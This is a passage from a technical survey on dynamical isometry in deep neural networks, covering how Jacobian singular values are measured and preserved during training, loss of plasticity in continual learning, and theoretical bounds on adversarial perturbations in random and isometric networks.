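In both comparisons that favored orthogonal mixing, the doubly stochastic mixers were poorly initialized. Those of Guo and colleagues began by averaging all streams equally, and those in the ARC-AGI model had already collapsed at initialization. In the small language model, the doubly stochastic mixers started close to the identity and stayed there, and orthogonal mixing had no advantage. Sengupta and colleagues predict that mixers starting near the identity would still collapse when training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, but nobody has tested this. Collapse does not necessarily ruin a model. Li and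 colleagues show that the mean of the streams in mHC behaves exactly like an ordinary residual network. DeepSeek's trained models also did better than a single-stream model, even though the product of their mixers over 30 or more layers averaged the streams almost equally.

### Which designs are isometric

The table classifies the designs for wide, deep networks.

| Design | Singular values | Classification |
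|---|---|---|
| Residual, unscaled ReLU branches | Mean square grows exponentially with depth | Neither |
| Residual, branches scaled by $1/\sqrt L$ | Bounded, with a width set by $c$ | Near isometry if $c$ is small, otherwise only criticality |
| ReZero or Fixup | All one at the start | Isometry at initialization |
| Plain with batch normalization | Mean square grows exponentially with depth | Neither |
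| Residual with batch normalization | Mean square grows as a power of depth | Neither, but the growth is slow |
| Attention without skip connections | Differences between tokens shrink toward zero | Neither |
| Doubly stochastic mixing, skip path only | One for the mean, usually below one for differences | Near isometry only close to a permutation, otherwise neither |
| Orthogonal mixing, skip path only | All one | Isometry; the full network also needs small branches |

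## Measuring isometry and keeping it during training

The theory so far describes untrained networks. Training changes the weights at every step, and no general formula predicts the resulting singular values, so we have to measure them.

### Estimating the singular values

Two operations multiply a vector by the Jacobian $J$ or its transpose without computing all the entries of $J$. A Jacobian-vector product carries a small input change $v$ forward through the layers and returns $Jv$. A vector-Jacobian product is backpropagation started from an output vector $u$, and it returns $J^Tu$. Each takes about as long as a few passes through the network. Some libraries offer only the second, but *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) notes that this is enough, because $J^Tu$ is linear in $u$ and differentiating it with respect to $u$ yields $Jv$.

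For a small network, one Jacobian-vector product per input coordinate gives all the columns of $J$, and a standard routine then computes every singular value. A classifier with ten scores needs only ten vector-Jacobian products, whatever the image size. The full matrix becomes impractical when the input and output both have many dimensions. *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (2021) gives its size as 196,608 by 196,608 for ImageNet-sized data, which takes about 155 gigabytes in single precision. In *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020), the Jacobians of ten samples took 16 gigabytes for a convolutional network.

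Power iteration finds the largest singular value without the matrix. It starts from a random vector and repeats

$$v \leftarrow \frac{J^TJv}{\|J^TJv\|}.$$

Each step multiplies the component of $v$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the most stretched direction comes to dominate. The estimate, $\|Jv\|$, can never exceed the largest singular value, so stopping early makes a network look safer than it is. If the top singular values are nearly equal, $v$ converges slowly, but this has little effect on the estimate because $\|Jv\|$ is almost the same for all the leading directions.

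*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) applies this method to small networks that solve Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly updating a state of 99,328 numbers. Ten iterations met the convergence test in 98.6 percent of 1,100 measurements. The models normally run in 16-bit precision, but the Jacobian calculations used 32-bit precision because they are sensitive to rounding.

The smallest singular value is harder to find. *MIMFlow* (2026), which measures the conditioning of an invertible image-generating network, repeatedly solves

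$$(J^TJ + \alpha I)\,w = v$$

for $w$, with a small $\alpha$ for stability, and uses the rescaled $w$ as the next $v$. The conjugate gradient method solves this system using only products with $J$ and $J^T$. Because the calculation works with squares, singular values below about 0.0003 of the largest disappear in single-precision rounding error. The effort is also pointless for an ordinary ReLU network, where many singular values are exactly zero.

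Random probes estimate averages over the whole spectrum. If each of the $N$ components of $v$ is $1$ or $-1$ at random, the average of $\|Jv\|^2$ is the sum of the squared singular values, as *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) proves. Dividing by $N$ gives their mean, $m_1$. One more backward product gives $\|J^TJv\|^2/N$, whose average is the mean fourth power of the singular values, $m_2$. The variance of the squared singular values is then $m_2 - m_1^2$.

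The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of probes, as *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) shows for a similar estimator. Wide networks need few probes. If $N$ is 1,000 and the squared singular values have mean and variance one, a single probe estimates the mean with a typical error of at most 4.5 percent. To estimate the full distribution, *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (2021) describes a method that also needs only matrix-vector products. From each random starting vector, it builds a small matrix whose eigenvalues and eigenvectors approximate the spectrum of the large matrix, and it averages the results.

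### A worked example

Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has the Jacobian

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The probe $(1, 1)$ gives $Av = (1.5, 1)$, with squared length 3.25. The probe $(1, -1)$ gives $(0.5, -1)$, with squared length 1.25. The other two possible probes only flip the signs, so they give the same squared lengths. The average squared length is 2.25, so $m_1$ is 1.125. Multiplying the two vectors by $A^T$ gives $(1.5, 1.75)$ and $(0.5, -0.75)$, whose squared lengths average 3.06, so $m_2$ is 1.53 and the variance is 0.27.

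Power iteration from $(1, 0)$ gives successive estimates of 1, 1.204, 1.269 and 1.279 for the largest singular value. The exact singular values are 1.281 and 0.781.

Suppose the next layer has the Jacobian $A^{-1}$, which has the same two singular values. The two-layer Jacobian is then the identity, whose singular values have a mean of one and a variance of zero, although neither layer is an isometry. An end-to-end measurement would miss the distortion between the layers, which matters for learning because the second layer's weight gradients depend on the signal it receives.

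In a network of constant width, if every layer preserves the length of every vector, so does the whole network. Small deviations can compound, though. If 100 layers have singular values between 0.99 and 1.01, the singular values of their product can lie anywhere from about 0.37 to 2.7. If the width changes, the network can fail to preserve length even when all the singular values of each layer are one. For example, one layer can embed two dimensions in four without distortion, and the next can keep only the two dimensions that the first left empty, so the product of the two layers is zero.

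### What to report

A useful report therefore gives the mean and variance of the squared singular values, and the largest singular value, for each layer and for the whole network. It describes the final classifier layer separately, because a Jacobian with ten rows gives little information about the hidden layers. Pennington and colleagues also use the ratio $m_1^2/m_2$, which equals one only if all singular values are the same. The ratio does not depend on overall scale, so it distinguishes uneven stretching from uniform growth. In the example above, $A$ has a ratio of 0.83.

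The Jacobian changes from input to input, so one measurement is not enough, and the spread and worst case matter as well as the average. Testing a single natural-looking direction can also mislead. In one of the Sudoku models, a disturbance along the direction the state was already moving in typically shrank to about 0.47 of its size at late steps on solved puzzles, yet the largest singular value exceeded one at all 750 states that *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* examined.

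### What ordinary training does to the spectrum

Pennington and colleagues tracked the singular values of orthogonal tanh networks during training on CIFAR-10. Networks that started near isometry stayed near it for some time. The smallest $q^*$ gave the best isometry at the start, but a larger, still small value preserved it best. That value also gave the fastest learning and the highest test accuracy. This is a correlation in one setting, and $q^*$ also controls how nonlinear the network is, so the experiment does not show that lasting isometry caused the better accuracy.

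Training tends to spread out the singular values. Haas and colleagues showed that networks whose on-off gates stay fixed during training approximately follow the same law as the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, in which a singular value $s$ changes at a rate proportional to $s^{2-2/L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. In a ten-layer network, a singular value of 2 therefore changes about 3.5 times as fast as a singular value of 1 if the loss gradient is equally strong in both directions, so larger singular values tend to grow faster. After Haas and colleagues trained such a network on MNIST images, its singular values had split into two clusters, which is consistent with a few directions accounting for most of the network's response. They describe their assumptions as deliberately strong, since the gates in real ReLU networks switch during training.

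There is also evidence from full-sized networks. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, examined 80 trained ImageNet classifiers. They measured the average growth rate per layer in the most stretched direction,

$$\lambda_0 = \frac{1}{L}\log s_{\max},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian. They call a network critical if $\lambda_0$ is zero and supercritical if it is positive. This is a different condition from $\chi = 1$, which concerns the mean square. A 100-layer linear network with critical Gaussian weights has $s_{\max} = 16.5$ and so counts as slightly supercritical.

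All 80 classifiers were supercritical, and those with $\lambda_0$ closer to zero were generally more accurate. Part of the excess above zero may come from the scale of the networks' scores. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy loss further by scaling up all its scores, which raises every singular value by the same factor. The ratio $m_1^2/m_2$ would distinguish this uniform growth from singular values becoming less equal.

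### Penalties, projections and activation functions

The simplest way to hold a network near isometry is to add a penalty on each weight matrix to the loss:

$$\|W^TW - I\|_F^2 = \sum_i (s_i^2 - 1)^2.$$

The subscript $F$ means we square and add all the entries. The $s_i$ are the singular values of $W$. Gradient descent on the penalty changes each $s_i$ at a rate proportional to $s_i(1 - s_i^2)$, which moves it toward one. The rate is zero at $s_i = 0$, so the penalty cannot restore a direction that $W$ maps to zero, but it does increase any small positive $s_i$.

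Convolutions need a different penalty, because flattening the kernel into a matrix and penalizing that matrix for not being orthogonal, as many researchers do, does not make the convolution an isometry. For example, a one-channel kernel with two entries of about 0.71 has length one, so it avoids the penalty, but it multiplies a constant signal by 1.41 and turns an alternating signal into zero. In *Deep Isometric Learning for Visual Recognition*, Qi, You and colleagues (2020) instead convolve the kernel with itself and penalize any difference from a kernel that leaves its input unchanged.

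Projection enforces orthogonality more strictly. The Newton–Schulz method repeats $W \leftarrow \tfrac12 W(3I - W^TW)$, which changes each singular value from $s$ to $s(3-s^2)/2$. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. The starting singular values must be below $\sqrt3$, so one first rescales the matrix, using power iteration to estimate its largest singular value. Very small singular values grow by only half at each step, so they need many more steps.

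Even perfectly orthogonal weights do not control the slopes of the activation function. A nonlinear activation function can still satisfy dynamical isometry, which concerns only infinitesimal changes. MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs, satisfies it exactly at almost every input, because its Jacobian is a permutation matrix wherever the two numbers in each pair differ. It maps both $(1, 3)$ and $(3, 1)$ to $(3, 1)$, so it can bring distant points together while preserving the size of every small change around each of them. Designers of certifiably robust classifiers also combine orthogonal layers with sorting. By the Mazur–Ulam theorem, a map from one normed space onto another that preserves all distances must be linear, apart from a shift. Qi and colleagues conclude that a designer has to trade isometry against nonlinearity, but dynamical isometry does not require a map to preserve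 all distances.

### Isometric networks on ImageNet

Qi and colleagues tested whether near-isometry could replace both normalization and skip connections in full-sized image classifiers. Their ISONet has three components:

- convolutions that start as the identity;
- the self-convolution penalty during training;
- a shifted ReLU, $\max(y, b)$, with a trainable threshold $b$ that starts at −1.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent. "Failed" means training did not converge or accuracy stayed below 40 percent. ResNet is the standard residual network with batch normalization.

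| Layers | Plain | Plain with batch normalization | ISONet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 65.67 | 68.98 | 67.94 | 69.67 |
| 34 | 63.09 | 69.43 | 70.45 | 73.29 |
| 50 | failed | 70.00 | 70.73 | 76.60 |
| 101 | failed | failed | 70.38 | 77.37 |

ISONet trained at depths where the other plain networks failed, but unlike ResNet, it gained almost nothing from layers beyond the 34th. With skip connections and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), the isometric design reached 77.08 percent at 101 layers, while a ResNet with dropout reached 77.99. As the basis of an object detector, it scored 36.2 at 34 layers, slightly better than ResNet's 35.0.

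The shifted ReLU accounts for most of the improvement. On its own, it raised the 34-layer plain network's accuracy from 63.09 to 67.35 percent. Adding either the identity initialization or the penalty gave about 68.5 percent, and adding both gave 70.45. With an ordinary ReLU, the other two components lowered accuracy to 46.83 percent. Signal propagation theory explains the drop. Orthogonal weights with scale one give a ReLU layer $\chi = 1/2$, so the network is not critical even with isometric convolutions, and its mean squared singular value after 34 layers would be about $6\times10^{-11}$.

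ISONet is only roughly isometric. If a neuron's input has mean zero and variance one, it exceeds −1 with probability 0.84. The formula for orthogonal weights then gives a relative variance of about 6.4 for the squared singular values after 34 layers, compared with 34 for ReLU. The accuracy figures therefore support moving toward isometry, but they also show a limit, since tripling the best penalty strength reduced accuracy from 70.45 to 69.32 percent.

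### Drift as a cause of lost plasticity

A network that learns a long series of tasks often gets worse at learning new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026) attribute this loss to drift away from isometry.

Rosseau and colleagues base their argument on the neural tangent kernel $K$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, one training step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the outputs by $-\eta K g$. A single learning rate suits every direction only if all eigenvalues of $K$ are equal, so equal eigenvalues are the best starting point when nobody knows which direction the next task will require. $K$ is a sum over layers, and each term combines the signals entering a layer with the sensitivity of the output to that layer. They therefore require isometry in every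 layer, because some terms would still be distorted if the layers' distortions only cancelled each other out across the network. They also assume that future inputs are spread evenly over all directions, which is not true of images.

Their optimizer, AdamO, combines Adam with the penalty on $W^TW$. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient size. Including the penalty in that estimate would make the penalty's strength vary from weight to weight, so AdamO applies it as a separate step. This added a few percent to the running time. The penalty can also revive dead ReLU neurons, which output zero for every input and get no gradient from the task. As the active neurons' weights move, the penalty rotates the dead neurons' weights to keep them orthogonal, and some dead neurons start to produce nonzero outputs again.

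The experiments included three supervised series: 200 rounds of memorizing random labels on CIFAR-10, 1,000 rounds of classifying images with newly shuffled pixels, and 1,000 rounds with shuffled CIFAR-100 labels. The isometric methods did better than the earlier remedies on all three, though only narrowly on the shuffled CIFAR-100 labels. In another experiment, game-playing agents trained for 20 cycles through four miniature Atari games. The standard agent gradually lost its ability to learn, while AdamO kept its performance throughout and matched or beat the alternatives. The methods that preserved plasticity also kept the singular values closer together.

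Normalize-and-Project, one of the earlier remedies, resets the overall size of each weight matrix, which keeps the mean squared singular value constant but does not control the spread of the singular values. Testing against it is therefore the closest the experiments come to comparing criticality with isometry, although it also adds normalization layers. The networks were shallow, with four hidden layers of 512 neurons in the fully connected supervised tests, so the results provide little evidence about very deep networks.

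*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes lost plasticity to gradient descent getting trapped when neurons saturate or become copies of one another. The two accounts overlap because two neurons with identical incoming weights give the weight matrix a singular value of zero, if the layer is no wider than its input. The penalty cannot separate exact copies, but it enlarges the slight differences between near-copies, so it can prevent them from merging.

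Vock and Meisel's 2025 experiments are consistent with those of Rosseau and colleagues. Across 2,000 two-class ImageNet tasks, networks trained in the ordinary way lost accuracy as $\lambda_0$ rose. Adding a penalty on $\lambda_0^2$ prevented most of this drop and worked as well as an existing method that reinitializes inactive neurons. The penalty constrains only the largest singular value, so full isometry may not be necessary.

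### A local rule that conflicts with the task

Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, tried to stop the drift without measuring the Jacobian. Their rule imitates homeostasis in the brain, where neurons adjust their connections to keep their activity steady. It defines a neuron's activity as the standard deviation of its output over a batch of images and compares this with the average activity of the input pixels. If the neuron is more active than the pixels, the rule moves some of its incoming weights toward zero by a fixed amount, and if it is less active, the rule moves them away from zero by the same amount.

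Without any task, the rule brought $\lambda_0$ close to zero in all the networks with nine hidden layers, whether their initial weights were far too small or far too large. During training on MNIST with plain gradient descent, $\lambda_0$ rose steadily. Applying the rule after each training step reduced the rise, and a large enough step size for the rule kept $\lambda_0$ near zero. But larger step sizes lowered test accuracy, and plain gradient descent was the most accurate. The rule's weight changes partly opposed those of gradient descent.

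Stable propagation and accuracy may be compatible despite this result. In the 2025 study, a penalty on $\lambda_0$ raised MNIST accuracy, with the best results at $\lambda_0 = 0$ and a moderate penalty. Because the penalty was part of the loss, gradient descent could adjust the weights for both aims at once. The homeostatic rule instead changes randomly chosen weights by fixed amounts, regardless of what they contribute to the task.

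### The cost of exact isometry

Exactly isometric hidden layers of constant width cannot discard irrelevant input directions. For example, if each of 784 pixels carries independent noise of size 0.1, the noise vector has a length of about 2.8, and it keeps that length through any number of these layers. An ordinary network can shrink it at every layer.

Only the final layer of an isometric classifier can remove the noise. If that layer reduces 784 dimensions to ten without stretching any of them, the typical noise in the scores has a length of about 0.32. For every image, the hidden layers must rotate whatever is irrelevant into the directions that the final layer ignores. MaxMin helps by folding distant inputs together, but every hidden layer stays sensitive to small changes.

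Unconstrained training moves a network away from isometry and concentrates its response in a few directions. Rosseau and colleagues accept this as part of learning. They treat equal sensitivity in all directions as the right state before a task is known, rather than enforcing it throughout training. They found that penalizing departures from isometry too strongly interferes with the task.

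## What isometry implies for small adversarial perturbations

An isometric Jacobian limits how far a small perturbation can move a network's scores. Whether the predicted class changes also depends on the margin, which isometry does not control. In random networks the margin is usually so small that, even with perfect isometry, an attacker can typically change the predicted class of a CIFAR-10-sized input with a perturbation of about 2 percent of the input's norm.

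### From singular values to a safe radius

If $f(x)$ is the vector of scores, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes it by approximately $J\delta$:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta, \qquad \|J\delta\| \le s_{\max}\|\delta\|.$$

An attacker who knows the network can reach this limit by moving the input along the direction that $J$ stretches most.

The approximation becomes a guarantee if the limit on the slope holds everywhere. Suppose the map from inputs to scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a perturbation of length $r$ changes the vector of scores by at most $r$. The most damaging change of that length lowers the predicted class's score by $r/\sqrt2$ and raises a rival's by the same amount, which closes the gap between them by $\sqrt2\,r$. No $\ell_2$ perturbation smaller than

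$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2}$$

can therefore change the class. A margin of 0.4 gives a safe radius of 0.283, twice the common test radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. With a Lipschitz constant of $K$ the radius is $K$ times smaller. If the constant were 1.65, the largest singular value of the 100-layer hard-tanh network with $p = 0.99$, the same margin would protect a radius of only 0.171.

The guarantee is much weaker in $\ell_\infty$. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by $\epsilon$ gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of about $55\epsilon$, so a radius of 0.283 covers changes of only about 0.005 per number, or 1.3 of 255 brightness levels.

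A similar first-order rule applies to the loss. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that an $\ell_2$ attack of size $\epsilon$ raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the length of its gradient with respect to the input. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of regularization and attacked them with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.5 percent of its range. Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, regardless of the regularization method. At least for small perturbations, the size of the gradient at the original image explains much of a trained network's vulnerability.

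### What isometry at one input leaves open

The exact change in the scores depends on the Jacobian at every point along the way:

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) = \int_0^1 J(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt.$$

Suppose a function of one variable has slope 1 within 0.01 of an input and slope 50 beyond that. A perturbation of 0.1 then changes the output by about 4.5 instead of 0.1. A ReLU network can behave like this because its slopes change abruptly when neurons switch on or off. Measuring singular values at test images cannot rule this out, so certified networks limit the Lipschitz constant of every layer by construction.

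Isometry removes the difference between random and adversarial perturbations in hidden layers as wide as the input, but not in the class scores. The Jacobian of a classifier has at most one nonzero singular value per class. Even if all ten singular values of a CIFAR-10 classifier equal one, a random perturbation typically changes the scores by only $\sqrt{10/3072}$, or 5.7 percent, of its length, because most of it lies in directions that don't affect the scores. An attacker can choose a direction in which the scores change by the perturbation's full length, which is about 18 times as much.

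The lower limit on the singular values helps the attacker. If all ten singular values equal one, $J^T$ preserves the length of every vector of scores, so the gradient of the gap between any two classes has length exactly $\sqrt2$. To first order, an attacker can reach the class boundary by moving the input by margin$/\sqrt2$, the same distance below which the Lipschitz argument rules out a change of class. If the network had smaller singular values in some directions, the attacker might need a larger perturbation for the same margin.

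Isometry thus fixes how fast the margin changes as the input moves, but not how large the margin is. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every slope and margin ten times as large without changing any decision, so we can't judge robustness from a slope of one without knowing the margin.

The data limit how large the margins can be. Suppose two correctly classified inputs from different classes are a distance $D$ apart and have margins $m$ and $m'$. From one input to the other, the gap between the two classes' scores must change by at least $m + m'$, but with a Lipschitz constant of 1 it can change by at most $\sqrt2\,D$. The two safe radii therefore add up to at most $D$. A classifier comes close to this limit only if its scores change mainly along directions that separate the classes, which isometry does not require.

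### Does isometry also preserve distances from below?

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* contains a proposition that would make dynamical isometry limit both how much a function stretches distances and how much it shrinks them. The proposition covers a differentiable function from $D$ to $N$ dimensions whose $\min(D, N)$ singular values all lie within $\epsilon$ of one. According to the proof, the distance between two outputs is at most $1+\epsilon$ times the distance between the inputs, by the mean value theorem, and at least $1-\epsilon$ times that distance, "by the same argument."

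The function maps the straight line between two inputs to a path at most $1+\epsilon$ times as long, so the outputs are at most $1+\epsilon$ times as far apart as the inputs. This argument doesn't give a lower limit on the distance between the outputs. If no direction is lost along the line, the path is at least $1-\epsilon$ times as long as the line, but it can bend back on itself and bring its ends close together.

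The lower limit fails for two simple functions whose singular values equal one everywhere. The projection $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto x_1$ maps all points with the same $x_1$ to the same output, however close together they are. Functions with fewer outputs than inputs, including nearly all image classifiers, have this problem. The curve $t \mapsto (\cos t, \sin t)$ has more outputs than inputs, but it gives the same output for inputs $2\pi$ apart.

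The proposition is only local, however, and has a slightly looser constant of $(1+\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$. It holds for $\epsilon > 0$ when there are at least as many outputs as inputs, because a differentiable function is close to its linear approximation near each point. If the two dimensions are equal and the derivative is continuous, the lower bound holds globally, which can be proved by applying the mean value theorem to the inverse function. Networks with kinks, such as those that use MaxMin, can still violate the lower bound.

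Resistance to small perturbations requires only the upper limit. Without the lower limit, a classifier can still have the opposite fault, excessive invariance, in which it ignores changes that should alter its answer.

### A perfectly isometric network that is easy to fool

Take a network with any number of orthogonal layers and no activation function, followed by a random vector $u$ of length one that produces a single score. If $Q$ is the product of the orthogonal matrices, the score is

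$$f(x) = u^TQx = w^Tx, \qquad w = Q^Tu,$$

and its sign determines the class. The hidden layers are perfectly isometric, and the gradient of the score is $w$, which has length one at every input. There are no steep regions elsewhere for an attacker to exploit.

The score $f(x) = w^Tx$ is still small compared with the input's length, because $w$ points in a random direction and is nearly perpendicular to any fixed input in high dimensions. The average of $(w^Tx)^2$ is $\|x\|^2/d$, so a typical score has magnitude about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. The nearest point on the class boundary is $x - f(x)\,w$, at a distance of $|f(x)|$, and a perturbation slightly longer than this in the same direction changes the predicted class. For $d = 3072$, the typical distance is about 1.8 percent of the input's length.

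If the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image have a root mean square of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image has a length of about 28. A perturbation of length 0.5 is typically enough to change the predicted class. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker needs to change each pixel value by only about 0.011, or three brightness levels. Random noise moves the score by only $1/\sqrt d$ of its length, so it would have to be about as long as the image to have the same effect.

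The Lipschitz certificate correctly guarantees that no perturbation shorter than $|f(x)|$ can change the sign of this network's output, and the attack uses a perturbation only slightly longer. Isometry makes the certificate as tight as possible, but the certified radius is small because $w$ is not aligned with the inputs.

The same estimate applies to nonlinear networks. If the hidden layers of a tanh network preserve the lengths of both the signal and small changes to it, a random readout of length one again gives a score of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ and a gradient of length about one. The small $q^*$ that makes the network isometric also makes it nearly linear, so the gradient should change little over such a short distance.

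Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proves a related result without assuming near-linearity. The network must have odd activation functions, such as tanh, and no biases. The first layer's weights must be random with no preferred direction, which allows both Gaussian and random orthogonal matrices. The later layers can have any weights independent of the first layer, and any width and depth. For a fully connected first layer with an even number $d$ of inputs and any $\tau > 0$, the probability is at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$ that the score is exactly zero or changes sign within a distance of

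$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{d-2}}\,\|x\|.$$

The proof uses the fact that rotating the input does not change the distribution of a random network. We can therefore fix the network and choose a random point on the sphere of inputs with the same length as $x$. Because the network is odd, the score has opposite signs at $x$ and $-x$, so each sign covers half the sphere (apart from points where the score is zero). In high dimensions, nearly every point of a sphere lies close to any given half of it, so nearly every input is close to one with the opposite sign.

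For 3,072 inputs and a probability of 90 percent, the formula gives 18 percent of the input's length, ten times the typical distance in the orthogonal example. The theorem proves that the perturbation exists but gives no algorithm for finding it. It places no condition on the singular values, so neither orthogonal weights nor a small $q^*$ exempts a network from it. The standard isometric tanh network meets the theorem's assumptions except that its biases are very small.

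### Random ReLU networks

Random ReLU networks of moderate depth have nearby adversarial examples for much the same reason. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri show in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that these networks behave locally like random linear functions. For an input of length $\sqrt d$, the score is at most a constant, the gradient's length is at least a constant, and the gradient barely changes within a fairly large ball around the input. One step along the gradient therefore reverses the score's sign.

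Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, had already proved that following the gradient for a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the sign of the network's output with high probability. They assumed Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers and a width that shrinks sharply from each layer to the next. Their proof relies on the smallest singular value of each weight matrix staying above some constant, even after the columns that belong to inactive neurons are removed. The gradient therefore cannot become small near the input, so following it for a short distance changes the sign. In this proof, the attack succeeds because the matrices are well conditioned, a property that normally helps training.

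Later work relaxed the conditions on width. Bartlett and colleagues allow any widths that do not differ exponentially and need only one gradient step of relative size $1/\sqrt d$, but their constants grow exponentially with depth. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and covered nearly every activation function in practical use. They show that the network is approximately linear along the gradient, which is easier to prove than near-linearity in a whole ball. In their theorem for networks with one hidden layer, the step may exceed $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ by a factor that grows arbitrarily slowly with $d$.

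An attacker cannot do much better than this in infinitely wide random networks. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) proves that the distance from an input $x$ to the class boundary in these networks is, with high probability, at least about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, again up to logarithmic factors. The result covers fully connected and convolutional layers, skip connections and pooling. In simulated residual networks, the median distance to an adversarial example scaled as predicted once the input had about 100 dimensions.

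The rate is more useful than the guaranteed distance. For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, the formula from De Palma and colleagues guarantees, with 90 percent probability, an $\ell_2$ distance of only about 0.0014 percent of the input's length. This is less than a thousandth of the typical distance in the orthogonal example, and they acknowledge that their constants are not sharp. Their guarantee is much stronger for a direction chosen in advance. With the same probability, moving the input by up to 6 percent of its length in that direction does not change the network's decision, whatever the dimension.

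Criticality has no effect on these distances in a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number and leaves its sign unchanged. Ordered, critical and chaotic networks built from the same random draws therefore make the same decisions and have the same adversarial examples. De Palma and colleagues' lower bound does not depend on the variances of the weights and biases either.

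The scale of the weights affects the loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues analysed ReLU networks with critical weights, including convolutional ones, using the approximation that each neuron is active half of the time regardless of its weights. They found that the expected length of each score's gradient does not depend on the input dimension $d$. But if the attacker can change each pixel by a fixed amount, the possible increase in the loss grows as $\sqrt d$.

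Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the effect of a small perturbation on a linear unit with a fixed average weight would grow in proportion to the input dimension $d$. But the weights must shrink as $1/\sqrt d$ to keep the unit's output at a constant size, which reduces the growth to $\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that initial weights small enough to remove this growth would also make the signal vanish in a deep network. Preserving the signal, which training requires, therefore conflicts with keeping the loss insensitive to small changes in many pixels.

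### Great depth and convolutions

At extreme depth, random ReLU networks have no adversarial examples, because hardly any change in an input's direction changes the decision. Bartlett and colleagues proved that with enormous width and at least $d^3$ layers, where $d$ is the input dimension, the score is almost the same for all inputs of the same norm, with probability at least 0.9. For $d = 3{,}072$ this means 29 billion layers, but the cause is the growing similarity between representations that Burkholz and Dubatovka described, which is already severe after 50 layers.

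This robustness is useless for classification, and isometry prevents it. The orthogonal network in the example keeps distinct inputs distinct at any depth, so its adversarial examples remain at a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ from $x$. An odd network cannot become constant either, because its score changes sign between $x$ and $-x$.

Daniely's theorem for odd activation functions also covers a convolutional first layer. A second theorem in the same paper covers convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth with Gaussian weights. In both, $d$ is the number of channels at each position, not the size of the whole image. The perturbation must be about $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length in the worst case and is shorter for typical inputs. Since color photographs have only three channels, neither theorem gives a useful distance for a convolution applied directly to pixels.

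Daniely and Mehalel (2026) show in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that if most of the $N_0$ numbers in the input are not close to zero, one gradient step of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{N_0}$ reverses the sign of the network's output with probability at least 0.95. They assume smooth activation functions, Gaussian weights, a fixed depth and a number of channels that shrinks by at least a constant factor per layer. Image classifiers usually start with three channels and add more, so the theorem fits layers in the middle of a network better than the first ones.

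To prove this, Daniely and Mehalel split the input into spatial frequencies, which a convolution processes separately, and bound the singular values for each frequency. With probability at least 0.99, all the singular values of a convolution lie between two positive constants. Their main proof needs only the upper constant. If the slope of the activation function also stays above some positive value, the lower constant gives a simpler proof. The gradient then cannot become small, and the score is only of constant size, so a perturbation of constant length changes the score's sign.

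### Width, depth and initialization scale

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, asked how width, depth and initialization affect ReLU networks in the lazy regime, in which training barely moves the weights. They measured sensitivity by averaging $\|J\delta\|$ over the data, the random weights and perturbations $\delta$ drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\epsilon$. For $L$ layers of width $m$ with $d$ inputs, $K$ outputs and critical weights, their upper bound on this average, divided by $\epsilon$, is up to a constant

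$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3m}{d}}\;e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{d}}.$$

As the width $m$ grows, the first term rises until $m = L^3/2$ (500 neurons for ten layers) and then falls rapidly. In very wide networks, only $\sqrt{K/d}$ remains, so further width has almost no effect on the bound. Greater depth raises the bound when $L^3$ is comparable to the width or larger. But at initialization, the mean squared singular value of a critical network does not depend on depth, so any harm from depth must come from training or be an artifact of a loose bound.

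LeCun initialization uses half the critical weight variance, which shrinks the bound by a further factor of $\sqrt2$ per layer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that robustness then improves exponentially with depth. For 20 layers the factor is about 1/500. But an untrained ReLU network without biases makes the same decisions with either variance, because its scores and margins shrink along with its sensitivity. The improvement would matter only if training restored the margins but not the sensitivity.

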